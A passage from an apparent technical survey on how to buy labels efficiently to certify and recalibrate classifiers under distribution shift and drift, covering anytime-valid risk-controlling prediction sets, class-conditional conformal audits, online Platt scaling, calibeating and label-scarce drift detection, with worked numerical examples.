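Prediction sets have the same form. The set contains the most probable classes until their probabilities add up to at least $\beta$, and the loss is 1 if it leaves out the true class. Bates and colleagues introduced the general idea under the name of risk-controlling prediction sets, for a single batch of labelled data. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, extend it to labels that arrive one at a time and let the operator decide which labels to buy. If $\hat\beta_t$ is the threshold after $t$ cases, they require

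$$\Pr\big(\rho(\hat\beta_t)\le\theta\ \text{ for every } t\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The guarantee must hold for every $t$ because an operator will check the results after each batch and relax the filter when they look good. Common guarantees do not allow this. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, point out that standard conformal prediction, the usual way to set such thresholds, bounds the miss rate only on average over all the calibration samples a team might draw. With 500 labels and a limit of 10%, the team's own threshold has a 48% chance of giving a miss rate above the limit. A larger safety margin gives high confidence only at one sample size fixed in advance. Hultberg and colleagues prove that if the team keeps adding labels and recomputing the threshold, the miss rate will almost surely exceed the limit again and again.

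The extra protection requires only a little more margin. With 1,000 labels and a 10% limit, their formulas allow an observed miss rate of 9.9% for the average guarantee, 7.2% for 95% confidence at that one sample size, and 6.5% for 95% confidence at all sample sizes together. They also show that, for corrections of this kind, the margin can't shrink faster than $\sqrt{\log\log n/n}$.

### A bet on each threshold

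Xu and colleagues keep an account of imaginary wealth for each value of $\beta$. It starts at 1, and each labelled case is a bet that the risk at $\beta$ is below $\theta$:

$$M_t(\beta)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\Big(1+\lambda_i\big(\theta-\ell_i(\beta)\big)\Big),\qquad 0\le\lambda_i\le\frac{1}{1-\theta}.$$

The bet size $\lambda_i$ may depend on earlier cases but not on case $i$. For the filter with $\theta=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.75$, each case without a loss multiplies the wealth by 1.015, and each harmful response that would have been released multiplies it by 0.265. If the true risk is exactly 2%, the average factor is $0.98\times1.015+0.02\times0.265=1$. If the true risk is 0.5%, the wealth tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 370 labels. With the largest permitted bet and no losses, the wealth reaches 20 after 149 labels, but a single loss would reduce it to zero.

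The chosen threshold is the least strict one for which every stricter setting has reached a wealth of $1/\delta$:

$$\hat\beta_t=\min\{\beta: M_t(\beta')\ge 1/\delta\ \text{ for all }\beta'>\beta\}.$$

For 95% confidence, $1/\delta$ is 20. Until some account reaches that level, the filter stays at $\beta=1$ and releases nothing.

The proof relies on Ville's inequality. If a quantity starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows on average, its chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. When $\rho(\beta)\ge\theta$, the expected factor at each step is $1+\lambda_i(\theta-\rho(\beta))\le1$, so the inequality applies to $M_t(\beta)$ however the operator chooses the bets. If $\hat\beta_t$ is unsafe at some time, meaning $\hat\beta_t<\beta^*$, then by the selection rule every setting stricter than $\hat\beta_t$, including $\beta^*$, has a wealth of at least $1/\delta$. If the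 risk changes continuously with $\beta$, then $\rho(\beta^*)=\theta$, so the probability that $\hat\beta_t$ is ever unsafe is at most $\delta$.

Because the argument uses only the account at $\beta^*$, the operator doesn't have to correct for the number of thresholds or how often anyone looks at the results. An account that reaches $1/\delta$ is positive evidence that a threshold is safe, whereas Afrin and Shihab's certificate could only reject a map that had failed to transfer.

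### Labelling some cases with known probability

So far every case needs a label. In the active version, the operator sees input $X_t$, computes a probability $q_t(X_t)$ and buys the label with that probability. Let $A_t$ be 1 if the operator buys it and 0 if not. The loss in the wealth formula becomes

$$\frac{A_t}{q_t(X_t)}\,\ell_t(\beta).$$

This is the inverse-probability weighting used in active testing, so the expected loss is still $\rho(\beta)$ and the proof goes through unchanged.

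The labelling probabilities must have a floor $q_{\min}>0$, and a low floor slows the method down. A labelled loss can be as large as $1/q_{\min}$, so the bets must satisfy $\lambda\le1/(1/q_{\min}-\theta)$ to keep the wealth from going negative. With $\theta=0.02$ and a floor of 0.1, even a perfect record takes about 1,500 responses to reach a wealth of 20. With a floor of 0.01, it takes about 15,000. If the operator labels every response with the floor probability, both cases use about 150 labels, so labelling a smaller random share spreads the same number of labels over a longer stream. To save labels, the operator has to label some responses with higher probability than others.

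A response blocked at a given strictness can't cause a loss at that setting, so its label adds no evidence about losses there. But relaxing the filter requires evidence about less strict settings, which would release some of the responses that the current filter blocks. Reviewers must therefore label some blocked responses too.

### The best policy and the risk predictor

A prediction of the loss can replace part of the missing information. Let $\hat r(x,\beta)$ be the predicted loss for input $x$, based on the model's own probabilities. For the filter, it is the harm score if the response would be released and 0 if it would be blocked. The weighted loss then becomes

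$$\hat r(X_t,\beta)+\frac{A_t}{q_t(X_t)}\big(\ell_t(\beta)-\hat r(X_t,\beta)\big).$$

Its expected value is still $\rho(\beta)$, because the weighted term corrects the predictor's average error. If a shift has made the scores misleading, the wealth grows more slowly but the guarantee still holds. The operator can keep improving the predictor as labels arrive, as long as each prediction uses only earlier cases.

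The best policy makes the wealth grow as fast as possible at thresholds that are in fact safe. Xu and colleagues use the inequality $\log(1+y)\ge y-y^2$, which holds for $y\ge-\tfrac12$. If $V$ is the variance of the corrected loss, the expected growth of the log wealth per case is at least

$$\lambda(\theta-\rho)-\lambda^2\big((\theta-\rho)^2+V\big).$$

Choosing the best $\lambda$ turns this into $(\theta-\rho)^2/\big(4[(\theta-\rho)^2+V]\big)$, provided that the bet stays small enough for the inequality to apply. Labelling should therefore make $V$ as small as possible. The best predictor is the true expected loss, $r^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X=x]$, for which

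$$V=\mathrm{Var}\big(r^*(X)\big)+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2(X)}{q(X)}\right],$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the loss given the input. If the operator can label a share $B$ of the stream on average, the best probabilities are

$$q^*(x)=B\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X)]},$$

as long as none of them exceeds 1. This is Neyman allocation applied to single cases instead of score bins. A response that the filter would release is most worth labelling when its chance of being harmful is near 50%. With an imperfect predictor, the square root of its expected squared error at $x$ takes the place of $\sigma(x)$.

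The paper's simulation is simple enough that we can calculate the possible gain. Scores are uniform between 0 and 1, a case with score $x$ is positive with probability $x$, and a loss is a negative case with a score of at least $\beta$. With $\theta=0.1$, the optimum is $\beta^*=1-\sqrt{0.2}=0.553$. For safe thresholds just above $\beta^*$, the number of cases needed is proportional to $V$, so the number of labels is proportional to $BV$.

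| Policy | $V$ | $BV$ | Labels, relative to labelling everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every case | 0.090 | 0.090 | 100% |
| Random 30%, best predictor | 0.254 | 0.076 | 85% |
| Best 30%, best predictor | 0.116 | 0.035 | 39% |

Most of the saving comes from choosing the cases, and the stream needs to be only 29% longer. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the operator knows the true probability for every score and can ignore all cases below the threshold. A working policy must keep the floor on $q$ and learn about several thresholds at once.

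### What the experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested two practical policies on this simulation and on ImageNet, with a risk limit of 10%, 95% confidence and a labelling budget of 30% of the stream. One policy computed $\hat r$ and $\sigma$ from the model's own probabilities, and the other adjusted both as labels came in. They compared these policies with labelling every case and with labelling a random 30%. They ran each method until it had collected 2,500 labels in the simulation or 3,000 on ImageNet.

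Both policies came closer to $\beta^*$ than either baseline at every number of labels. With every method, fewer than 5% of runs ever used an unsafe threshold. Xu and colleagues show the savings only as curves, so the size of the gain on ImageNet is hard to state. Learning from the new labels added almost nothing there, which suggests that the pretrained classifier's probabilities already predicted its errors well.

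These label savings may not hold after a shift. The ImageNet test used a pretrained classifier on ordinary ImageNet images, so it doesn't show how many labels the policies save when the scores have become misleading. If the scores are misleading enough, a policy could need more labels than random choice would, although its thresholds would still be valid.

### One fixed distribution

The proof assumes that every case in the stream comes from the same distribution. That distribution can differ from the source distribution in any way, because the method uses only target labels to certify the threshold. Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot that predicts how people around it will move. In a new building, the robot can start with the most cautious setting and relax it as it observes how people behave there.

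If behaviour in the building later changes, the guarantee no longer applies, and the wealth built up earlier makes the method slower to react. For the filter with $\lambda=0.75$, suppose that a setting has a risk of 0.5% for 2,000 labelled responses. The logarithm of its wealth is then about 16. If the risk jumps to 5%, two and a half times the limit, the method still treats the setting as safe for about another 255 labels, until the wealth falls below 20.

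Hultberg and colleagues use importance weights to extend their guarantee to a target that differs from the labelled data. The weights must be known exactly, and the target must still stay fixed. They list misspecified weights as an open problem.

### Guarantees for every class

An average guarantee can hide a class that the prediction sets usually miss. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues set a single threshold on Office-Home clip art and applied it to photographs. The sets contained the true class 98.1% of the time overall but only 19.2% for the worst class. Setting a separate threshold for each class on the clip art raised the worst-class figure to 86.4%.

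Separate thresholds worked less well under other shifts. On DomainNet, when the data changed from sketches to photographs, they raised coverage of the worst class from 45.6% to 61.7%. But average coverage over the weakest tenth of the classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the prediction sets grew from 4.9 classes to 13.9. When an action-recognition model was moved to a different motion sensor, the worst class had almost no coverage with either method. The source thresholds alone were not enough to predict which of these outcomes would occur.

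Their label-free limit explains why. Its proof, like Afrin and Shihab's, compares two targets with identical inputs. Suppose that in both targets, a fifth of the patients have a certain disease and lie in region $B$ of the input space. Another fifth lie in region $A$, where the model gives the disease a low probability. Nobody in $A$ has the disease in the first target, but everybody in $A$ has it in the second. To cover 90% of the disease cases in the second target, a label-free method has to list the disease for at least 80% of the patients in $A$. Because the inputs are identical, it lists the disease for the same patients in the first target, which adds at least $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ unnecessary classes to the average set.

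### The labelled audit

Han and colleagues remove the ambiguity with target labels from every class. Let $s(x,c)$ measure how badly class $c$ fits input $x$, for example as 1 minus the model's probability for the class. The prediction set contains every class with $s(x,c)\le\hat q_c$. For $K$ classes, a tolerated miss rate $\theta$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the audit handles each class separately:

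1. Take $m_c$ labelled cases that truly belong to class $c$, and sort their scores $s(x,c)$ from smallest to largest.
2. If $(1-\theta)^{m_c}>\delta/(2K)$, set $\hat q_c=\infty$, so that every prediction set includes the class.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest rank $k$ for which a binomial count with $m_c$ trials and success probability $1-\theta$ has at most a $\delta/(2K)$ chance of reaching $k$. Set $\hat q_c$ to the $k$-th smallest score.

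The threshold can be too low only if at least $k$ of the $m_c$ scores fall below the true cutoff for 90% coverage. Each does so with probability at most 0.9, so the third step makes this unlikely enough for all the classes to be safe together. An infinite threshold is always valid, but a set that includes the class for every input says nothing about it. The smallest number of labels that gives a finite threshold is

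$$m_{\min}=\left\lceil\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{\log(1/(1-\theta))}\right\rceil .$$

For 90% coverage and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Classes | Labels per class | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 570 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 100 | 79 | 7,900 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 |

These minimums are specific to this algorithm, which uses half of its permitted failure probability to limit how far coverage overshoots. Using all of it for validity would lower the minimum to 51 labels per class for 10 classes and 73 for 100.

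At the minimum, the threshold is the largest score in the sample, so the sets are much larger than they need to be. With 57 labels, average coverage is about 98% instead of 90%. To keep the coverage of every class between 90% and $90\%+\varepsilon$, the total cost is of order

$$\frac{K\log K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor $K$ comes from each class having its own threshold, and the factor $\log K$ from needing all the thresholds to be right at once. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many labels. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, a normal approximation with a correction for skewness gives roughly 900 labels per class for 10 classes and 1,350 per class for 100 classes.

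Han and colleagues also prove that a fixed sampling plan can't improve on this order in the worst case. They put the classes into pairs, and within each pair a hidden sign determines which class needs the higher threshold. Getting all the thresholds right requires identifying every sign. The chance of misidentifying a pair's sign falls exponentially with $\varepsilon^2$ times the pair's number of labels, so each of the $K/2$ pairs needs about $(\log K)/\varepsilon^2$ labels to make a mistake in any pair unlikely.

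The proof assumes that the number of labels for each class is fixed before labelling begins. An adaptive rule could stop labelling early for classes whose scores are tightly grouped and use the remaining labels for classes that are still uncertain. How many fewer labels this would require is an open question.

### Finding cases from rare classes

The audit needs cases from each true class, but a case's class is unknown until it is labelled. If a class makes up 1% of the stream, finding 57 cases takes about 5,700 random labels on average. Han and colleagues simulated this for 345 classes with 31,395 random labels, enough for 91 per class if spread evenly. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the thresholds were infinite. To make every threshold finite with 90% probability, the rarest class needed an expected count of about 1.5 times the minimum of 91.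 That requires about 47,000 labels if the classes are equally common and about 184,000 for the uneven population.

Labelling the cases that the model assigns to a rare class would find members of that class faster, but it would invalidate the guarantee. The members that the model misses have the highest values of $s(x,c)$, and this sample would omit most of them, so the threshold would be too low. Inverse-probability weights could correct the proportions, but the audit's binomial calculation does not allow for weights.

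The guarantee requires many labels even when the cases are easy to find. Han and colleagues tested a model that recognises 60 actions from recordings of body movement on people who were not in the source data. With 19 target labels per class, ordinary class-by-class conformal thresholds covered the weakest tenth of the classes 75.7% of the time. Source thresholds achieved 79.3%, and the ordinary thresholds needed about 42 labels per class to match that. The audit's thresholds became finite at 74 labels per class. Its prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as the ordinary ones with 79 labels per class, and still 2.25 times as large with 149. A team that only wants good average performance for each class needs far fewer labels than one that needs joint 95% confidence.

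### Auditing where the model fails

When there are too few labels to set a separate threshold for each class, a team can instead group cases by how reliable the model is on them. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old model fixed and divides a random sample of target labels into two parts. One part is used to train an audit model, which predicts the probability $\hat r(x)$ that the old model is right on input $x$, and the other is used to set the thresholds.

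They combine the two models in two ways. With two classes, the audit model can supply new probabilities, $\hat r(x)$ for the class the old model chose and $1-\hat r(x)$ for the other class. Standard conformal prediction then sets one threshold, which guarantees average coverage however poor the audit model is. The second way is to set separate thresholds for groups defined by $\hat r$, for example above and below 0.7. This guarantees coverage within each of these groups, again on average over calibration samples.

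Coverage on the cases that are truly unreliable depends on how well the audit model finds them. If $G$ is such a group and $e$ is the share of all cases that the audit model puts on the wrong side of the cutoff, coverage within $G$ is at least

$$1-\theta-\frac{(1+\theta)\,e}{\Pr(G)} .$$

Suppose that 10% of the target is unreliable and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases. At a nominal coverage of 90%, the lower bound on coverage is only 68%. Small groups are also hard to calibrate. If a team uses half of its 200 labels for calibration, about ten of those will fall in a group that makes up 10% of the target, and a finite threshold for 90% coverage requires at least nine.

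Zhou and colleagues tested the method on images of tissue that may contain tumours. The old model was trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the target images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 target labels, every method reached 90% coverage overall. Standard conformal prediction and temperature-scaled scores covered the unreliable images too rarely, and retraining the model made the sets too large for all images. The audited methods improved coverage on the unreliable images while keeping the sets about as small as the standard ones. Because only a tenth of the target images had shifted, the test shows that the method can find a shifted minority but leaves open whether it works when most of the data has shifted.

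In these tests, Zhou and colleagues labeled only randomly chosen target cases. Setting the thresholds requires a random sample, but training the audit model doesn't, because its training data affect the quality of the groups but not the validity of the average guarantee. A team could therefore set aside a random calibration sample first and then choose the audit model's training cases actively, for example by picking cases where the old model is most likely to be confidently wrong.

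## Deciding when to ask for labels as the data keep changing

The guarantees in the previous section hold only while the target distribution stays fixed, and often it doesn't. Spammers start new campaigns every week, and the economy affecting a credit model's borrowers changes from year to year. A shift that continues over time is called drift. A label collected in January is evidence about the distribution in January, so under drift the labelling budget has to be spread over time as well as across the range of scores.

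### How long to keep old labels

Suppose that a team labels $r$ random cases a day at some score and estimates the current frequency of correct predictions there by averaging the labels from the last $w$ days. If one label has variance $v$, the average has variance $v/(rw)$. If the true frequency moves steadily by $d$ a day, the estimate also lags behind, because the average label is $w/2$ days old. The mean squared error is therefore

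$$\frac{v}{rw}+\frac{d^2w^2}{4}.$$

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

$$w^*=\left(\frac{2v}{r\,d^2}\right)^{1/3},$$

at which the RMS error is about $0.87\,d\,w^*$. As an example, let the true frequency be near 0.8, so that $v=0.16$. The team buys ten labels a day, and the frequency falls by 0.001 a day, or ten percentage points in 100 days.

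| Window | Labels | Noise | Error from old labels | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 32 days | 320 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| 100 days | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 365 days | 3,650 | 0.007 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

The best window is 32 days. Averaging labels over a full year gives more than six times the error, although it uses 11 times as many labels. With the best window, halving the error takes eight times as many labels a day, the same rate as for histogram binning on a fixed distribution.

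A window that suits slow drift gives poor estimates after a sudden change. If the frequency jumped by 0.2 ten days ago, 22 of the 32 days in the window predate the jump, and the estimate is still off by 0.14.

The formula also shows how to spread a label budget over time. The squared error is proportional to $(d/r)^{2/3}$, so the best $r$ is proportional to $d^{2/5}$, provided that fast and slow periods both last longer than the window. A period when the data drift ten times as fast should get about 2.5 times as many labels a day. But nobody knows $d$ in advance, and when $p(y\mid x)$ changes but the inputs don't, only labels can reveal the change.

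### Online Platt scaling

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, update a Platt map after every label instead of refitting it on a window. Let $z_t$ be the log-odds of the model's probability for a yes-or-no outcome $y_t$. The method predicts $p_t=\sigma(a_tz_t+b_t)$, starting from $a=1$ and $b=0$, which leaves the scores unchanged. Once $y_t$ is known, it takes a step that lowers the log loss:

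$$g_t=(p_t-y_t)\begin{pmatrix}z_t\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_t=A_{t-1}+g_tg_t^{\top},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}a_{t+1}\\b_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a_t\\b_t\end{pmatrix}-10\,A_t^{-1}g_t .$$

The matrix $A_t$ starts at 100 times the identity. Suppose the first case scores 0.95. If the outcome is 0, the map's slope falls to 0.74 and its intercept to −0.09, so the next score of 0.95 becomes 0.89. If the outcome is 1, the map hardly changes, and the next score of 0.95 becomes 0.952. Since $A_t$ accumulates over the whole stream, later labels change the map less than early ones.

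The guarantee concerns regret, the amount by which the method's total log loss exceeds that of the best single Platt map chosen in hindsight. If all scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99 and the comparison covers maps with $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le B$, the regret after $T$ labels is at most

$$2(e^B+10B)\log T+1$$

for any sequence of inputs and outcomes. With $B=1$, which covers every temperature of 1 or more, the average excess loss after 5,000 labels is at most 0.044 per case. However, the best single map may suit no part of a drifting stream. If cases with a score of 0.8 are positive 90% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, the best fixed probability for them is 0.7, which is wrong by 0.2 throughout.

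In experiments, the method adapted better than this guarantee requires. Gupta and Ramdas built three artificial streams of 6,000 cases, trained a model on the first 1,000 and recalibrated it on the rest. In the covariate stream, the average input moved from 0 to 24 while the probability of a positive outcome alternated between 0.1 and 0.9 every five units. While the model still predicted well, the Platt map left its predictions almost unchanged. Around case 3,750, no Platt map could have improved the predictions much, and the method mainly made them less confident. By the last 500 cases, the model's predictions were the reverse of the truth, and the method corrected them by using a Platt map with a negative slope.

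The method also adapted well to the other two kinds of drift, both of which suited a Platt map. In the label stream, the share of positives fell from 95% to 5%, which by Bayes' rule changes only the map's intercept. In the conditional stream, the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 moved towards 0.5, which a smaller slope can represent.

Gupta and Ramdas also created covariate drift in four public datasets by sorting the cases, for example bank customers by age. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than both the raw model and a fixed Platt map. It did only slightly better than a Platt map refitted at regular intervals on all the labels so far.

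### Calibeating

Foster and Hart's calibeating corrects errors that a Platt map can't represent. It uses the map's outputs only to sort cases into bins, then forecasts the average of the earlier outcomes in each case's bin. If the map gives 0.75, and 85% of the earlier cases it scored between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, the new forecast is 0.85. Adding this step to online Platt scaling gave the lowest calibration error in all of Gupta and Ramdas's comparisons, with and without drift, and the forecasts separated the outcomes almost as well as they did without it.

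This version has no calibration guarantee, because an adversary who saw each forecast could always choose the less likely outcome. A second version chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts in each bin, which the adversary can't anticipate. With bins of width $\varepsilon$, its expected calibration error after $T$ labels is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{2}{\varepsilon\sqrt T}$$

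for any sequence of outcomes. Lowering this bound to 0.1 takes 160,000 labels with bins of width 0.1, and no other width needs fewer.

### Optimal recalibration of an online predictor

A calibrated forecaster can still be useless, so *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) also limits how much accuracy the new forecasts can lose. Their expected calibration error must be at most $\varepsilon$, and their expected Brier score may exceed that of the original forecasts by at most $\varepsilon^2$. At each step, the algorithm weights the penalties for miscalibration and added loss, then draws a forecast from a distribution that keeps the weighted sum small whichever outcome follows.

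The algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ labelled cases, compared with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for the best earlier method. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is 8,000 instead of 160,000, ignoring constants. Hu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than this order. The hard case in their proof has no drift, and the original forecasts are the true probabilities, spread over about $1/\varepsilon$ values. Each value needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels before the observed frequency comes within $\varepsilon$ of it.

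Their drift experiment used a network that distinguishes photographs of cats and dogs with 89.6% accuracy. They replayed its 2,000 test images 100 times in random order, and from the midpoint of this stream of 200,000 cases they flipped each label with probability 0.2. This is a pure conditional shift, since the images and the network's outputs stayed the same. Over the whole stream, the calibration error was 0.154 for the original network, 0.058 with calibeating and 0.012 with the new algorithm. Calibeating followed by the new algorithm gave an error of 0.013 and the best Brier score. Its accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 78.6% for the new algorithm alone.

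These figures don't show how quickly the methods adapted, because errors before and after the change can cancel. If 98% of the images in a bin are dogs before the midpoint, the flips reduce the share labelled as dogs to 78.8% after it. A constant forecast of 88.4% would have no calibration error over the whole stream but would be wrong by almost ten percentage points in each half. Gupta and Ramdas's measure on the public datasets has the same weakness, which they avoided in their artificial streams by comparing forecasts with the known probabilities at different times.

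### What partial labelling loses

Online Platt scaling, calibeating and optimal recalibration all use the true outcome of every case. That is realistic for clicks on advertisements but not for medical diagnoses.

Suppose a team labels each case with a fixed probability, independently of everything else, and updates the map only on the labelled cases. If the outcomes don't depend on which cases the team labels, the bound on average excess loss depends on the number of labels instead of the length of the stream. Labelling 10% of 5,000 cases raises the bound from 0.044 to 0.32 per case, which is nearly half the log loss of always predicting 0.5. The team also waits ten times as long to collect the same evidence after a change. Collecting the 8,000 labels needed for optimal recalibration with $\varepsilon=0.05$ would take 80,000 cases.

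Choosing which cases to label also biases the bin averages that calibeating uses as forecasts. Inverse-probability weights can correct this bias, as in active testing, but the published guarantees do not cover weighted updates. If the rule never selects some kind of case for labeling, a change in those cases never affects the forecasts.

### Buying labels after an alarm

A team can use fewer labels by monitoring the unlabelled data and requesting labels only when the data seem to have changed. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) uses two tests in sequence. In one version, the first test tracks the classifier's average uncertainty. When uncertainty rises significantly, the method requests labels for a window of cases on each side of the suspected change, and the second test checks whether classifiers trained on one window fail on the other. The second test removes many false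 alarms, and the method detected drift better than a standard detector that used far more labels.

The second test can't detect a change that the first one misses. In the stream of cats and dogs, the network's uncertainty was the same before and after the labels started to flip, so only a false alarm would have led to a request for labels. Yu and colleagues measure drift detection and classification accuracy, not calibration, but a calibration failure that left the network's uncertainty unchanged would go undetected for the same reason.

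Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measured calibration on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. Each year, their rule leaves the credit model alone if the inputs have shifted little, recalibrates it if they have shifted moderately and the expected calibration error is high, and retrains it if they have shifted a lot. Compared with retraining every year, the rule cut the cost of interventions by about 73% with a modest loss of AUROC.

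The comparison assumes that all outcomes are known and counts only the cost of interventions, so it doesn't show how many labels the decisions need. The rule also doesn't respond to a high ECE when the inputs look stable, as they do under a pure conditional shift. Rahman and Tabassum judge the policies by how much the AUROC and ECE change from year to year, so a model that is equally miscalibrated every year counts as stable.

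### Looking for local drift

Some changes affect only part of the input space, such as one machine in a factory. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, divide a budget of 20 labels per time step between following up suspicious regions and exploring the rest. Their method, PASS, works in three steps:

1. Choose earlier labelled points with probability proportional to their squared prediction errors, and label new points close to them.
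2. Divide the input space into cells and spend the exploration share on cells chosen at random, favouring those that have gone longest without a label.
3. Combine the new errors with earlier ones in a running average that gives recent steps more weight, and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit.

The tests of PASS used four artificial regression problems with two to eight inputs. The outcome shifted by one to three times the noise level in 1% of the input space. With an even split between the two uses and limits that allowed one false alarm every 200 steps on average, PASS detected abrupt drift 38.6% faster than random sampling.

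The table gives the average number of steps before an alarm for different exploration shares.

| Problem and size of shift | 20% exploration | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, equal to the noise level | 120 | 147 | 128 |
| Two inputs, three times the noise level | 18 | 21 | 25 |
| Eight inputs, equal to the noise level | 110 | 124 | 180 |
| Eight inputs, three times the noise level | 19 | 21 | 29 |

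Less exploration usually gave faster detection, but each test had only one drifting region. The tests therefore measure how much exploration slows detection, but not its main benefit, which is finding a second change while the method is following up the first. Pyeon and colleagues prove that the method never permanently stops sampling any cell, but this guarantee can take a long time to have an effect. Their eight-input problem has 65,536 cells, so ten exploration labels per step would need more than 6,500 steps to visit each cell once.

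The method monitors regression errors, and applying it directly to class probabilities would request labels for the wrong cases. Even with perfect calibration, squared error averages 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0.03 at a score of 0.97. The first step would therefore keep selecting uncertain cases even if nothing had changed. To look for miscalibration, it would need to use the average signed gap between score and outcome in each region.

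### Judging whether to change a deployed model

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to decide whether adjusting a deployed model helps. Its controller, PORTAL, compares the unchanged model with adjusted candidates, such as one that recomputes the network's internal normalisation from each incoming batch. PORTAL records every candidate's predictions before requesting labels, so each label can test all of them. It then requests labels where the candidates disagree and stops when the remaining label budget can't change which candidate is ahead.

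On images in four visual styles, always applying the strongest adjustment gave only 22.6% accuracy when images of the same class arrived together, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model and 51.3% for PORTAL. Where the adjustment worked well, PORTAL mainly saved labels. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, PORTAL reached 79.3% accuracy with 612 labels, while a rule that labelled a fixed number of images per batch used 7,065 for nearly the same accuracy. But always applying the adjustment gave 79.7% without any labels.

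Zhang and colleagues measure only accuracy, and PORTAL can't decide whether to recalibrate. It merges candidates that predict the same classes, and temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so a model and its recalibrated version would count as one candidate. A team could compare Brier scores instead. If the old probability is $s$ and the new one is $q$, a label $y$ favours the new one by

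$$(s-y)^2-(q-y)^2=(s-q)(s+q-2y).$$

The difference is zero where the two probabilities agree, so labels at those scores can't help to choose between them.

### A standing share of random labels

Past evidence can stop a controller from requesting the labels that would contradict it. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing the true classes while keeping the predictions fixed. A version of PORTAL that kept all its old counts did not request labels, and its accuracy late in the stream was 22.5%, compared with 72.2% before. Multiplying old counts by 0.9 at regular intervals, so that they gradually lost influence, raised the late accuracy to 67.7%.

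Another version regularly requested labels to check whether its evidence still held. With at most 120 labels per stream, it returned to the best candidate within ten batches of a change in 92% of streams when the change was abrupt and 80% when it was gradual. While conditions were stable, its accuracy was only 0.12 percentage points below that of the best fixed choice.

Labels collected to check a model are less useful if they come only from regions already under suspicion. Suppose that a new model is 5 percentage points more accurate than the old one, but the sampled cases understate its advantage by 8 points. The comparison then favours the old model by 3 points on average. If the difference on a single case has a standard deviation of 0.5, a team relying on this comparison will choose the less accurate model 62% of the time with 25 labels and 88% with 400.

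Reserving a fixed share of the budget for random cases limits this risk and loses fairly little efficiency, since random labels also help to fit the map. In the earlier temperature example, a label at the best score was worth 1.64 random labels. If a fifth of the labels are random, the average value falls to 1.51, a loss of 8%. Random selection also gives every case some chance of being labeled, and no importance weight relative to random sampling can exceed 5.

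Labeling a few randomly chosen cases each day finds widespread changes much sooner than rare ones. If a team labels 20 cases a day and picks four of them at random, a change affecting a tenth of all cases has a 95% chance of receiving at least one random label within about a week. For a change affecting 1% of cases, this takes 75 days. One label is rarely enough to confirm a change, however. If accuracy on the affected tenth has fallen to 75% while confidence is still 95%, the team needs about 19 labels from that group to establish the gap at two standard errors, which takes 47 days of random sampling. It can shorten this by moving its other 16 daily labels to the group once the first random labels there look suspicious.
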